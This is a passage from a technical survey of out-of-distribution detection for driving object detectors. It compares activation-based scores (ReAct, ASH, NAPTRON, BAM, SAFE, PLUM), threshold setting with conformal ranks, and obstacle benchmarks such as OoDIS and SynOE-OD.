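Sun and colleagues set c at the 90th percentile of activations on known data. ASH, from Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead sets the smallest activations of each vector to zero, often 65% to 90% of them. It has three variants:

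- ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged.
- ASH-B replaces each of them with s₁/n, where s₁ is the sum of the original vector and n is the number of activations that remain.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₂ is the sum after pruning.

The table shows both methods applied to invented vectors of five activations. The detector has only one class, "pedestrian", so the energy is minus that class's logit, which is the sum of the first three activations. ReAct caps activations at 3, and ASH removes the lowest 60% of activations in each vector.

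| Treatment | Pedestrian | Logit | Deer | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1) | 7.5 | (8, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 8.5 |
| ReAct | (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1) | 7.5 | (3, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| ASH-P | (3, 2.5, 0, 0, 0) | 5.5 | (8, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 8.0 |
| ASH-B | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) | 10.0 | (5, 0, 0, 5, 0) | 5.0 |
| ASH-S | (18.5, 15.4, 0, 0, 0) | 33.9 | (24.3, 0, 0, 3.0, 0) | 24.3 |

With unmodified activations, the deer looks more familiar than the pedestrian because of a single activation of 8. ReAct removes most of that activation's influence. Pruning alone doesn't help because it keeps the 8. ASH-S works here because pruning removes 45% of the pedestrian's total activation but only 10% of the deer's. This makes s₁/s₂ larger for the pedestrian, so ASH-S scales up the pedestrian's remaining activations more.

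ReAct stores one number and ASH stores nothing. For each box, ReAct compares every activation with its stored number, ASH finds a percentile, and both run the final layer again. The detector should take its labels and confidences from the original vector so that mAP stays the same. Sun and colleagues found that also using the clipped vector for classification lowered accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

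With an ImageNet classifier applied to whole images, ReAct reduced average FPR95 over four sets of unknown images from 58.41% with plain energy to 31.43%, and ASH-B reduced it to 22.73%. Montoya and colleagues found the opposite on boxes from a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K.

| Score | FPR95, MS-COCO / OpenImages (%) | AUROC, MS-COCO / OpenImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 64.4 / 60.3 | 72.4 / 73.3 |
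| ReAct | 95.1 / 97.4 | 65.7 / 58.8 |
| ASH | 81.0 / 77.3 | 48.9 / 49.0 |

ASH was no better than chance. Both methods also did worse than plain energy on a detector trained with VOS.

The likely reason is that the pattern seen in classifiers doesn't hold for these boxes. According to Sun and colleagues' analysis, clipping helps when unknown inputs have more skewed activations than known ones. If a large, nearby car produces the highest activations in the frame, clipping removes evidence that the car is known and leaves a weakly activated deer unchanged. Setting the ceiling too low can also do harm. On ImageNet, lowering it from the 90th to the 65th percentile raised ReAct's FPR95 from 31% to 75%. Before using either method, a builder should plot the activations of known boxes next to those of some real unknown objects. If the unknown objects don't have the larger peaks, there is little reason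 to expect an improvement.

### Comparing on/off patterns with NAPTRON

Olber and colleagues' method, NAPTRON, uses only whether each unit is active, not the size of its activation. Most detectors use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, so each unit is either on (positive) or off (zero). NAPTRON records this as a string of ones and zeros. For a new box, it counts the positions where the string differs from each stored string of the predicted class. The score is the smallest of these counts, which are called Hamming distances.

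The pedestrian in the ReAct example has the pattern 11111 and the deer has 10111, so their Hamming distance is 1. The deer's activation of 8 and the pedestrian's activation of 3 both become 1, so a very large activation cannot distort the score. But if a deer activates the same units as a pedestrian, but more strongly, NAPTRON cannot distinguish them.

A pattern of 1,024 units takes 128 bytes, one thirty-second as much as the full vector, so 200,000 boxes need about 26 MB. The detector still has to compare each new box with every stored pattern of its predicted class, but comparing bits is fast, and the implementation processes all stored patterns in parallel. The builder has to set a distance threshold for known objects because requiring an exact match is unrealistic. In Olber and colleagues' plot for the class "bottle", distances run from roughly 175 to 325 units.

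The driving test took known and unknown objects from the same BDD100K footage, so a method could not tell them apart just by recognising a different kind of photograph. The detectors learned four classes (pedestrian, bicycle, car and traffic sign), and the other six, including trucks, buses and riders, were treated as unknown. The test counted only boxes that overlapped a labelled object.

| Detector | FPR95: NAPTRON / energy / confidence (%) | AUROC: NAPTRON / energy / confidence (%) |
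|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 76.03 / 79.87 / 83.58 | 69.90 / 71.65 / 65.54 |
| RetinaNet | 87.38 / 90.81 / 87.87 | 64.68 / 54.38 / 60.41 |
| FCOS | 77.91 / 87.78 / 86.15 | 69.78 / 55.28 / 63.34 |

NAPTRON's main advantage is on the one-stage detectors, where its AUROC is 10 to 15 points higher than energy's. On Faster R-CNN, the two are close. None of the results is good enough for a reliable alarm, since even at the best FPR95 the detector accepts three quarters of the boxes on unknown objects as known. The task is hard partly because trucks and riders closely resemble cars and pedestrians. Deer and debris might be easier, but this test has no such objects.

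### Enclosing the training data in boxes with BAM

*Outside the Box* (2019) developed the box abstraction monitor for classifiers. In its simplest form, the monitor stores the minimum and maximum of each activation over the training data and flags any vector with an activation outside its range. These ranges define a box in feature space, not a rectangle in the image.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that one region per class is often too coarse. In the example with pedestrians around (8, 1) and (8, 7), a single region might span 7 to 9 for upright and 0 to 8 for texture, which would include a deer at (8, 4). Clustering the vectors first gives two regions, with texture from 0 to 2 and from 6 to 8, and the deer lies outside both.

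BAM applies this to the feature vectors of a Faster R-CNN.

1. It collects the vectors of each predicted class from the training images.
2. It divides them into clusters of about ρ vectors each on average, using the k-means algorithm. Wu and colleagues tested values of ρ from 100 to 300.
3. For each cluster, it stores the minimum and maximum of every activation.
4. It enlarges the regions until they contain 95% of the known vectors.
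5. In operation, it flags a box if no region of the predicted class contains its vector.

To decide how far to enlarge the regions, BAM measures the distance from a vector h to a region with limits aᵢ and bᵢ:

d(h) = Σᵢ max(aᵢ − hᵢ, 0, hᵢ − bᵢ)

The deer at (8, 4) is at a distance of 2 from either region.

Without the enlargement in step 4, the monitor would flag a large share of ordinary cars, because each vector has 1,024 activations and a single one outside its recorded range raises an alarm. If a cluster contains 200 vectors, a new vector from a known object has up to a 1% chance of falling outside the recorded range of any given activation. That averages up to about ten violations per vector.

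Wu and colleagues compared BAM with VOS on detectors trained on BDD100K, using unknown objects from three sets of general photographs.

| Backbone | VOS, FPR95: MS-COCO / OpenImages / Pascal VOC (%) | BAM, FPR95: MS-COCO / OpenImages / Pascal VOC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.93 / 41.85 / 53.56 | 37.77 / 31.25 / 47.58 |
| ResNet-101 | 37.27 / 21.26 / 45.70 | 23.41 / 8.52 / 32.47 |
| RegNetX-4.0GF | 42.91 / 34.16 / 46.77 | 38.87 / 26.74 / 47.70 |

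BAM did better in eight of the nine cases, without retraining. On KITTI, a set of German driving images, its FPR95 with a ResNet-50 was 3.69% on MS-COCO, compared with 15.97% for VOS. Wu and colleagues didn't compare BAM with nearest neighbours, which can also represent a class with several groups, so it's unclear whether using regions is better than storing the vectors themselves.

With 7,000 regions for the class "car", the stored limits would occupy about 57 MB at four bytes per number. On an RTX A4000 graphics card, the monitor increased the processing time for an image with 1,000 proposals from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds. Checking only the boxes that pass the confidence threshold should add much less time.

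The main weakness is empty space inside the regions. If two activations always rise and fall together, the known vectors lie along a diagonal, but the region also includes the corners where one is high and the other low. An unknown object in such a corner is classified as known. Smaller clusters reduce the empty space but leave fewer vectors to define each range. BAM computes the number of clusters for each class by dividing its number of vectors by ρ and rounding down, so a rare class with fewer than ρ vectors would get no region. A reimplementation should guarantee at least one.

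BAM's final decision is only yes or no. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) extends BAM with a graded, distance-based score and also uses activations from convolutional layers.

### Training a small network on activations with SAFE

SAFE keeps the detector's weights fixed and trains a small additional network to score each box. This network takes the box's activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1, with higher values for unknown objects.

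Wilson and colleagues looked for sensitive layers, whose activations preserve differences between images. They chose convolutional layers that are on residual connections and directly followed by batch normalisation. A residual connection carries a block's input past its other layers. A ResNet-50 backbone has four such convolutional layers. SAFE pools each layer's feature map inside the predicted box to one number per channel and joins the results into a vector of 3,840 numbers.

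The additional network needs examples of unknown objects, and SAFE makes them from known ones:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the detector's loss, so this changes each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the detector's output worse. ODIN uses a similar step on every image at run time, whereas SAFE needs it only for training. Wilson and colleagues take the detector's predicted boxes for the clean image and extract activations from the same places in the clean and perturbed images. The small network then learns to tell clean objects from perturbed ones. They used ε = 8 for ResNet-50, and values between 4 and 8 worked consistently well.

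In the best-known result, SAFE lowered FPR95 on OpenImages to 17.7%, from 48.3% with VOS. The detector used a RegNetX-4.0GF backbone, with everyday photographs from Pascal VOC as known data. With the same backbone and BDD100K as known data, SAFE lowered FPR95 from 27.24% to 13.98% on OpenImages and from 36.61% to 21.69% on MS-COCO. With a ResNet-50 instead, SAFE reached 16.04% on OpenImages and 32.56% on MS-COCO.

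The choice of layers made a large difference on Pascal VOC with OpenImages. With a ResNet-50, using the four selected layers gave an FPR95 of 20.06%, compared with 26.73% for all 60 convolutional layers and 66.10% for random sets of 16 layers that excluded those four.

In operation, SAFE stores no training vectors, only the small network, which has on the order of ten million weights. For each frame, it pools four feature maps the detector has already computed, then runs the small network once per box. It also tolerates inaccurate boxes. Its AUROC on BDD100K barely changed when Lee and colleagues shifted the boxes.

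SAFE's serious weakness is that it seems to recognise the kind of photograph more than the object. A score that depends only on objects should have an AUROC of 50% when comparing empty boxes from BDD100K with empty boxes from the sets of unknown images, but SAFE's was 43 points away from that. Lee and colleagues also replaced the known objects from Pascal VOC with objects of the same classes from MS-COCO, so that known and unknown objects came from the same collection. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points from its 78.6% in the standard test, which left it close to chance. The AUROCs of Energy, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours changed by at most 3.4 points.

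SAFE's training probably contributes to this. The perturbation alters fine pixel patterns across the whole image but leaves the objects' classes unchanged, so the small network can succeed by detecting altered texture. General photographs also differ from driving footage in texture, colour and compression, but a deer filmed by the vehicle's camera does not. SAFE could so miss the deer and, after a change of camera or image processing, flag ordinary cars. Before relying on the published figures, a builder should train and test SAFE on footage from the vehicle's camera, with known and unknown objects in the same frames.

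## Choosing the layer and setting the alarm threshold

The builder of a detector that reads activations must choose which layer to read and how unfamiliar a box must look before the system raises an alarm. PLUM (Pooled, Leveled, Unit-norm Mahalanobis) is the version of the Mahalanobis score that Lee and colleagues published in November 2026. It is a useful example because they tested the two choices separately on BDD100K. PLUM leaves the detector's weights unchanged and needs no examples of unknown objects.

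### PLUM step by step

Lee and colleagues run a trained Faster R-CNN on 10,000 BDD100K training images and keep every box it draws. They use half of the images to compute the class means and the covariance matrix, a quarter to derive a correction for box size, and the last quarter for reference boxes. When the detector later draws a box around a deer, PLUM scores the box as follows.

1. It takes the output of the last backbone stage, a feature map with 2,048 channels, and pools the part inside the deer's proposal to a 7 by 7 grid.
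2. It averages the 49 cells into one vector of 2,048 activations, which discards where in the box each feature appeared.
3. It divides the vector by its length.
4. It computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean and reverses the sign, so that a higher score means a more familiar box.
5. It assigns the box to one of eight groups, according to its size (four levels) and whether it touches the image border.
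6. It subtracts the score that is typical for a box of that area in that group, using a straight line in the logarithm of the area.
7. It ranks the result among the reference boxes of the same group. A low rank raises the alarm.

Suppose the deer's box measures 150 by 250 pixels and lies away from the border. Its group has 3,414 reference boxes. If 20 of them score no higher than the deer, the deer's rank is 21/3,415, or 0.6%, so a 5% threshold flags it.

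Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, explain why step 3 helps. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance tends to depend on the length of the feature vector, so an unknown object with weak activations can be mistaken for a known one. Scaling every vector to length 1, as SIREN also does, largely removes this dependence.

The covariance matrix in step 4 has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from roughly 100,000 boxes. PLUM therefore blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix, using a standard formula for the proportions. PLUM adds little computation at run time, because the detector computes the backbone's feature map anyway and the distance takes about four million multiplications per box.

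### Which layer to read

To compare layers, Lee and colleagues kept the distance and the ranking the same and changed only the source of the activations. The table gives averages over unknown objects from MS-COCO and OpenImages.

| Layer of the BDD100K Faster R-CNN | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, first residual stage | 89.6 | 51.6 |
| Backbone, second | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Backbone, third | 94.9 | 30.0 |
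| Backbone, last | 96.3 | 19.1 |
| Box head, first fully connected layer | 88.2 | 62.0 |
| Box head, second fully connected layer | 86.6 | 70.2 |
| Logits | 84.1 | 55.2 |

AUROC rises through the backbone, then drops at the start of the box head. The earlier Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use features from the second fully connected layer, which has the worst FPR95 in the table.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that nothing in training makes layers built only for the known classes keep other information, such as the texture of a deer's coat. Some of that information may survive in a few directions of the feature space, where a specially trained classifier could find it, but a distance sums over all directions and dilutes it. The division between these layers and the backbone isn't strict, because the backbone also learns from the detector's training. However, the backbone normally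 starts from weights trained on ImageNet, which is probably why it retains more general features.

The box head's sensitivity to where the object sits inside the box could also explain part of the drop, but it can't easily explain all of it. On the Pascal VOC detector, AUROC had already fallen from 93.0% to 82.3% in the feature pyramid, a set of convolutional layers between the backbone and the box head. Deformable DETR, which has no such box head, showed a similar pattern on BDD100K, where AUROC was 94.4% in the backbone and 87.6% in the decoder that follows it.

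The 89.6% for the first backbone stage is suspiciously good. That stage responds mostly to edges and fine texture, so some of the separation probably comes from differences in the kind of photograph, as with SAFE.

Evidence from other tasks supports reading a fairly deep layer, but not the same layer for every task. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared layers of DINOv2, a general-purpose pretrained network, for finding road anomalies. Layers 16 and 21 of 24 worked better than the early layers and the final one. Lee and colleagues' explanation for a weak final layer doesn't apply here, because DINOv2 was not built for a list of road classes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that for whole images and models used without further training, a single intermediate layer gave small and inconsistent gains at best over the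 final one.

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several hidden layers outperformed the logits, but the best layer depended on the kind of unfamiliar input. Early layers were good at detecting changed image conditions. In a vehicle, this sensitivity would cause false alarms in the rain.

For a Faster R-CNN with a distance-based score, the last backbone stage is the sensible place to start. A builder who repeats the comparison should first apply the grouped ranking to every layer. On Pascal VOC, with a single reference set for all boxes, the logits had a higher AUROC than the last backbone stage, at 78.0% against 74.2%. With grouping and the size correction, the logits fell to 76.9% and the last backbone stage rose to 93.0%.

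### Why one threshold is unfair

The score of a known object depends on its bounding box as well as its class. A distant car covers few cells of the feature map, and a car cut off by the image border may show only its bumper. The features of both may lie far from the class mean.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the consequence with invented distances for a set of boxes, half small and half large. Known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a spread of 1, and unknown objects lie 2 farther out at either size. A single threshold that accepts 95% of all known boxes falls at 11.28. It flags 10% of the small known boxes and practically none of the large ones, and it catches 76% of the small unknown objects but none of the large ones. Separate thresholds flag 5% of the known boxes and catch 64% of the unknown objects at each size.

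The real detector behaves much the same way. The next table shows results for the last backbone stage on BDD100K, with the threshold set at a rank of 5%.

| Reference boxes | False alarms across the eight groups | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set for all boxes | 0.0–36.6% | 94.4 | 38.8 |
| Grouped by size | 3.4–36.2% | 96.2 | 19.3 |
| Grouped by size and border contact | 2.6–5.3% | 95.9 | 22.0 |
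| The same, with the size correction | 2.6–5.8% | 96.3 | 19.1 |

With a single set, the system would flag more than a third of the known boxes in one group and almost none in another. A builder who checks only the overall rate, which is still about 5%, would not notice this. Grouping by size halves FPR95 but still leaves one group at 36.2%, apparently small boxes at the border. Adding border contact to the grouping fixes this.

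Grouping can also worsen a benchmark result by removing a cue that is useful mainly on that benchmark. With Deformable DETR, it raised FPR95 on BDD100K from 24.6% to 28.3%. Only 2.7% of the known boxes touched the image border, compared with about a third of the unknown ones, because the unknown objects came from general photographs. With a single reference set, contact with the border counts as a sign of an unknown object, which improves the score on this test but would do little to help detect a deer in the middle of the road.

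### The rank formula and its guarantee

For a box with score S and n reference scores r₁, …, rₙ from the same group, the rank is

u = (1 + number of rᵢ ≤ S) / (n + 1)

The system flags the box if u is at most α, the chosen false-alarm level. Statisticians call this conformal ranking, and u a conformal p-value. The guarantee for a known box in group g is

P(u ≤ α | known, g) ≤ α

If nothing distinguishes the new known box from the reference boxes, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking. With 99 reference boxes there are 100 places, so the chance of landing in the lowest five is 5%. The "+1" counts the new box itself. Without it, a box that scored below every reference would have a rank of zero, and the system would flag it however strict the level.

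The guarantee holds for any score, even random numbers, which would flag 5% of known boxes and only 5% of unknown ones. The ranking controls false alarms, but whether the detector finds the deer depends on the layer and the distance.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a builder has only one set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. Smaller sets carry more risk. With the 44,333 references in PLUM's largest BDD100K group, the true false-alarm rate at the 5% level would typically be within about 0.1 percentage points of 5%. With the 68 in its smallest group, the rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

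### Where driving footage strains the assumption

The guarantee requires the new box and the reference boxes to be exchangeable, which informally means that they are equally likely to appear in any order (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Boxes from a drive don't meet this condition well because consecutive frames show the same cars. *CHAMP* (2024), a paper on estimating human poses, notes that exchangeability typically fails when the reference data come from a single video. A thousand boxes from one traffic jam may represent only 30 vehicles, so the reference boxes should come from many drives.

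Weather and darkness are harder to deal with because they last. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 2% by day and 10% at night, and three eighths of the test images were taken at night. The overall rate on the test is 5%, but a driver who sets out after dark faces a 10% rate for the whole journey.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured a shift of this kind for a different threshold, the confidence at which a detector keeps a box. They set it so that the detector would miss at most 20% of known objects. With a threshold set on clear days in BDD100K, the miss rate at night was 28% to 36%. Separate night thresholds restored the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 spurious boxes per image.

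A builder could add day and night to PLUM's groups in the same way. Fog would be harder because the vehicle has to identify which group applies, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog. Each further division also leaves fewer references per group. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* that separate thresholds for each class may be unstable for rare classes.

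PLUM strains the assumption in another way by taking its references from images the detector was trained on. Known objects in new images might look less familiar than those, which would cause extra false alarms. Lee and colleagues checked this with a second bound that needs no exchangeability:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + δ

δ is the largest amount by which the share of new known boxes at the low end of the scores exceeds the share of reference boxes there. On BDD100K, δ was at most 5.2 percentage points in any group, compared with 49.1 points for a single reference set. Measuring δ requires only footage of known objects, so a builder can repeat the check for night, rain or a new camera.

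Because PLUM doesn't use the labels, its references may include boxes on unlabelled cones. These boxes probably take up many of the lowest places in the ranking, so a new cone has to look stranger than they do to raise an alarm. Keeping only boxes that match a labelled object, as Olber and colleagues do, would avoid this, but the threshold would then also flag more of the detector's ordinary mistakes.

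### What 5% means on the road

Lee and colleagues' 206,339 known boxes come from the BDD100K validation set. Du and colleagues and *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) both report that this set has 10,000 images, which gives an average of 20.6 boxes per image. If 5% of those boxes raise false alarms, there is about one false alarm per frame. A system would then raise about ten false alarms per second at 10 frames per second, and about 31 at 30 frames per second, the rate at which the BDD100K videos were recorded according to the *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) survey.

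This rate is too high for a system that brakes on a single alarm, even though the ten alarms each second probably come from fewer than ten objects. A car that looks odd in one frame will probably look odd in the next. A few of the alarms may also be correct, since the benchmark counts every box in a BDD100K image as known.

The obvious response is a stricter threshold, but this misses more unknown objects. Lee and colleagues report the share missed at the 5% level only. The other values in the table below are estimates that assume the scores of known and unknown boxes follow bell curves of equal width. With the distance between the curves fitted to the 5% result, this model predicts an AUROC of 95.1% for MS-COCO and 97.3% for OpenImages, compared with measured values of 95.1% and 97.5%. The model is therefore reasonable overall, but its estimates are less certain at the strictest levels.

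| Threshold on the rank | False alarms per frame | False alarms per hour at 10 frames per second | Unknown boxes missed, MS-COCO / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 74,000 | about 14% / 7% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 37,000 | 24% / 14% (measured) |
| 1% | 0.2 | 7,400 | about 49% / 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 740 | about 77% / 64% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% roughly doubles the share of unknown boxes missed. At 0.1%, the detector would miss most unknown boxes and still raise a false alarm about every five seconds. Any objects that were ignored, and so never got a box, would add to these misses.

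A strict threshold can also disable the alarm for some boxes. The lowest possible rank in a group with n references is 1/(n + 1), so a group needs at least 99 references before any box in it can reach 1%. The following table lists PLUM's groups for BDD100K. Size is the square root of the box's area, in pixels of the network's resized input image.

| Size | At the border | Reference boxes | False alarms at 5% | False alarms at 1% |
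|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 112 | No | 44,333 | 5.08% | 0.95% |
| Under 112 | Yes | 1,065 | 4.07% | 0.55% |
| 112–224 | No | 3,414 | 4.39% | 0.78% |
| 112–224 | Yes | 561 | 4.32% | 1.28% |
| 224–448 | No | 1,136 | 4.66% | 1.35% |
| 224–448 | Yes | 430 | 2.60% | 0.15% |
| 448 and over | No | 68 | 4.65% | 0% |
| 448 and over | Yes | 97 | 5.82% | 0% |

The last two rows show zeros because no box of that size can raise an alarm at the 1% level, whatever it contains. Large boxes usually belong to the nearest objects, for which an alarm is most urgent. At the 0.1% level, which requires 999 references, four of the eight groups would have no working alarm. The estimates of missed objects don't account for this effect, so the detector could miss more objects than estimated.

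Lee and colleagues used 10,000 of the roughly 70,000 training images as references. Using all 70,000 in the same proportions would give the two smallest groups about 475 and 680 references, enough to set the threshold at 1% but not at 0.1%. Merging groups would also provide more references, but it would bring back some of the unfairness.

A builder can limit the share of false alarms among all alarms instead of fixing the false-alarm rate per box. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this, on average, for conformal ranks of independent test points. The procedure sorts the ranks of the m boxes in a frame, finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest rank is at most k × q/m, where q is the permitted share, and flags the boxes with the k lowest ranks. With 20 boxes and q = 10%, a deer that is the only box with a low rank must have a rank of 0.5% or less to be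 flagged.

This works less well when unknown objects are rare. In a frame with only known objects, every alarm is false, so the limit still permits an alarm in one such frame in ten. At 10 frames per second, that is one per second. Boxes in the same frame also aren't independent. *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) offers a procedure for continuous streams that controls the same share no matter how the ranks depend on each other.

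A threshold on single boxes is far from practical if the target is one false alarm per hour. At 10 frames per second, the detector draws about 740,000 boxes on known objects in an hour, so the threshold would have to be about 0.00013%. Each group would then need about 740,000 reference boxes before a box in it could trigger an alarm. A practical system therefore has to combine evidence from several frames.

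## Making the detector report objects it would ignore

Better layers, thresholds and combinations of frames help only with objects that the detector draws a box around, so recall cannot exceed the share of unknown objects that get a box. In the RoadObstacle test by Ilyas and colleagues, that share was 25.5% for a detector trained only on known classes.

Training with STUD or VOS doesn't raise this limit much, if at all, because their unknown examples are feature vectors. These train the detector to classify boxes, but not where to draw them.

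### The OoDIS benchmark

FPR95 and AUROC don't count missing boxes, so a fair test needs images in which every unknown object has a labelled box. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) built such a benchmark from three existing sets of road images. RoadObstacle has 412 test images of staged obstacles, usually one or two per scene. RoadAnomaly has 100 photographs from the web, some showing flocks of sheep. Fishyscapes Lost and Found has 275 images, mainly of lost cargo on the road. The earlier labels marked which pixels were anomalous but didn't separate individual objects. The new labels give each object its own outline and box, which raised the count in RoadAnomaly from 262 connected regions to 739 objects.

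The known classes are the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a set of images from German streets. Detectors may train on other data too, but not on labelled examples of the test anomalies. The scoring leaves out ambiguous regions such as bridges and the backs of street signs. In RoadObstacle it also leaves out everything beyond the drivable area, so a spurious box on the pavement does not lower the score, although it might matter in a vehicle.

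The main measure is AP for the single class "unknown", averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This average is strict because a box that overlaps a fallen crate with an IoU of 0.62 counts as correct at only three of the ten thresholds, though it would probably be accurate enough for braking. AP50, which uses only the 0.50 threshold, is closer to what a vehicle needs.

### Pixel scores and text prompts

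Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel a score for belonging to an unknown object, so it cannot skip an object as a detector can. The difficult part is grouping the pixels into separate objects. UGainS, the best of the three methods Nekrasov and colleagues tested, picks points in regions with high anomaly scores and passes them to SAM, a pretrained segmentation model, which outlines an object around each point.

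UGainS had an average AP of 25.2% when scored on outlines but only 11.1% when scored on boxes. Nekrasov and colleagues explain that a small error at the edge of an outline barely changes how much the outlines overlap but can shift the box considerably. UGainS also made about 12 predictions per image but still missed most of the objects. It did worst on small objects, with an outline AP of 8.5% for those under 1,000 pixels, compared with 34.4% for those of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels.

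Open-vocabulary detectors do much better. One of them, Grounding DINO, was trained on far more kinds of object than any driving dataset covers, so it can often find a crate or a dog without further training. With several prompts combined, it reached an AP of 48.5% on RoadObstacle and 22.7% on each of the other two sets. The results depend on the prompt wording, since a single prompt gave almost the same AP on RoadObstacle, 48.3%, but only 19.5% on RoadAnomaly.

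### How SynOE-OD adds an "unknown" class

Ilyas and colleagues propose SynOE-OD, which uses Grounding DINO to prepare training data, including images from nuImages. The detector in the vehicle then needs neither a prompt nor a second model.

1. ChatGPT supplies a list of 90 objects that would be unusual in a street scene, including deer, sofas, cardboard and tyres. This happens only once.
2. SynOE-OD picks a region to repaint, either a labelled known object (here the car) or a patch of empty road, and a word from the list, such as "deer".
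3. It cuts out a square around the region. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints a deer there, and SynOE-OD pastes the result back into the image.
4. Grounding DINO examines the square with a prompt that names both "deer" and "car". If it finds a deer, its box becomes the training box, with the label "unknown". If it finds a car, the generator has merely painted another car, so SynOE-OD restores the original pixels and label. If it finds nothing, SynOE-OD drops the box.
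5. A pretrained detector trains further on the edited images, with one extra class for everything labelled "unknown".

In ordinary training, predicting a box on an unlabelled deer counts as a mistake. Here the painted deer is a target like any car, so the detector learns to place a box on it and give it the right label.

The nuImages training set contains 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects from seven classes and 15,604 painted unknown objects. Real traffic cones and barriers are not among the seven classes and apparently stay unlabelled. If so, the detector would learn to report painted cones and ignore real ones. A builder who has labels for real cones and barriers should probably add these objects to the "unknown" class.

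### How many obstacles it finds

Ilyas and colleagues compared SynOE-OD with VOS and with a detector trained only on the known classes. All three learned the known classes from nuImages. The test sets included RoadObstacle, RoadAnomaly and LostAndFound, the larger set from which the Fishyscapes images come. In the table, a false detection is a box reported as unknown that matches no labelled unknown object.

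| Test set | Detector | Objects found | Recall | False detections | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | VOS | 16 of 557 | 2.9% | 17 | 1.4 |
| RoadObstacle | Known classes only | 142 of 557 | 25.5% | 144 | 11.3 |
| RoadObstacle | SynOE-OD | 474 of 557 | 85.2% | 471 | 47.6 |
| RoadAnomaly | VOS | 291 of 731 | 39.8% | 2,359 | 2.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | Known classes only | 445 of 731 | 60.9% | 6,772 | 2.4 |
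| RoadAnomaly | SynOE-OD | 419 of 731 | 57.3% | 1,222 | 25.2 |
| LostAndFound | VOS | 334 of 1,928 | 17.3% | 921 | 2.1 |
| LostAndFound | Known classes only | 553 of 1,928 | 28.7% | 3,932 | 5.4 |
| LostAndFound | SynOE-OD | 1,245 of 1,928 | 64.6% | 2,565 | 29.8 |

On RoadObstacle, all three detectors were correct in about half of the boxes they reported, but SynOE-OD found more than three times as many obstacles as the detector trained on known classes. It still made 471 false detections, or 1.1 per image, which would be about 11 per second at 10 frames per second. SynOE-OD therefore also needs evidence from several frames before a vehicle can act on its detections.

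The detector trained only on known classes has the highest recall on RoadAnomaly, but it was scored generously. It has no "unknown" class, so in a vehicle it would report none of the 445 objects as unknown. Ilyas and colleagues counted every box it drew as a report of an unknown object, so a sheep labelled "pedestrian" counts as found. A correct box on an ordinary car also counts as a false detection, which must account for some of its 6,772 false detections.

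SynOE-OD's weakness on RoadAnomaly probably comes from the flocks, since its training images have at most three painted objects each. With a ResNet-50 backbone, its AP on this set was 60.9% for large objects and 3.7% for small ones. Missing half the sheep in a flock is less serious than one would think from the recall, as long as the vehicle stops for the sheep it detects.

Ilyas and colleagues also submitted three detectors to OoDIS, this time trained on edited images from both nuImages and Cityscapes. Two are versions of DINO-DETR, a transformer-based detector with a fixed class list. The third is Grounding DINO with further training.

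| Method | RoadObstacle, AP / AP50 (%) | RoadAnomaly, AP / AP50 (%) | Fishyscapes, AP / AP50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 8.1 / 11.6 | 11.7 / 17.5 | 15.6 / 24.3 |
| Grounding DINO, prompts only | 48.5 / 77.6 | 22.7 / 33.3 | 22.7 / 33.4 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 | 48.8 / 79.4 | 26.9 / 35.8 | 35.3 / 55.3 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with Swin-L | 57.6 / 87.5 | 25.7 / 32.1 | 35.9 / 49.5 |
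| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6 / 85.1 | 29.4 / 37.3 | 39.2 / 55.8 |

SynOE-OD gets its best RoadObstacle score, 57.6%, with the large Swin-L backbone, compared with 48.5% for prompted Grounding DINO. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it only matches prompted Grounding DINO, but this is still useful because SynOE-OD uses a fixed-class detector and needs no prompt.

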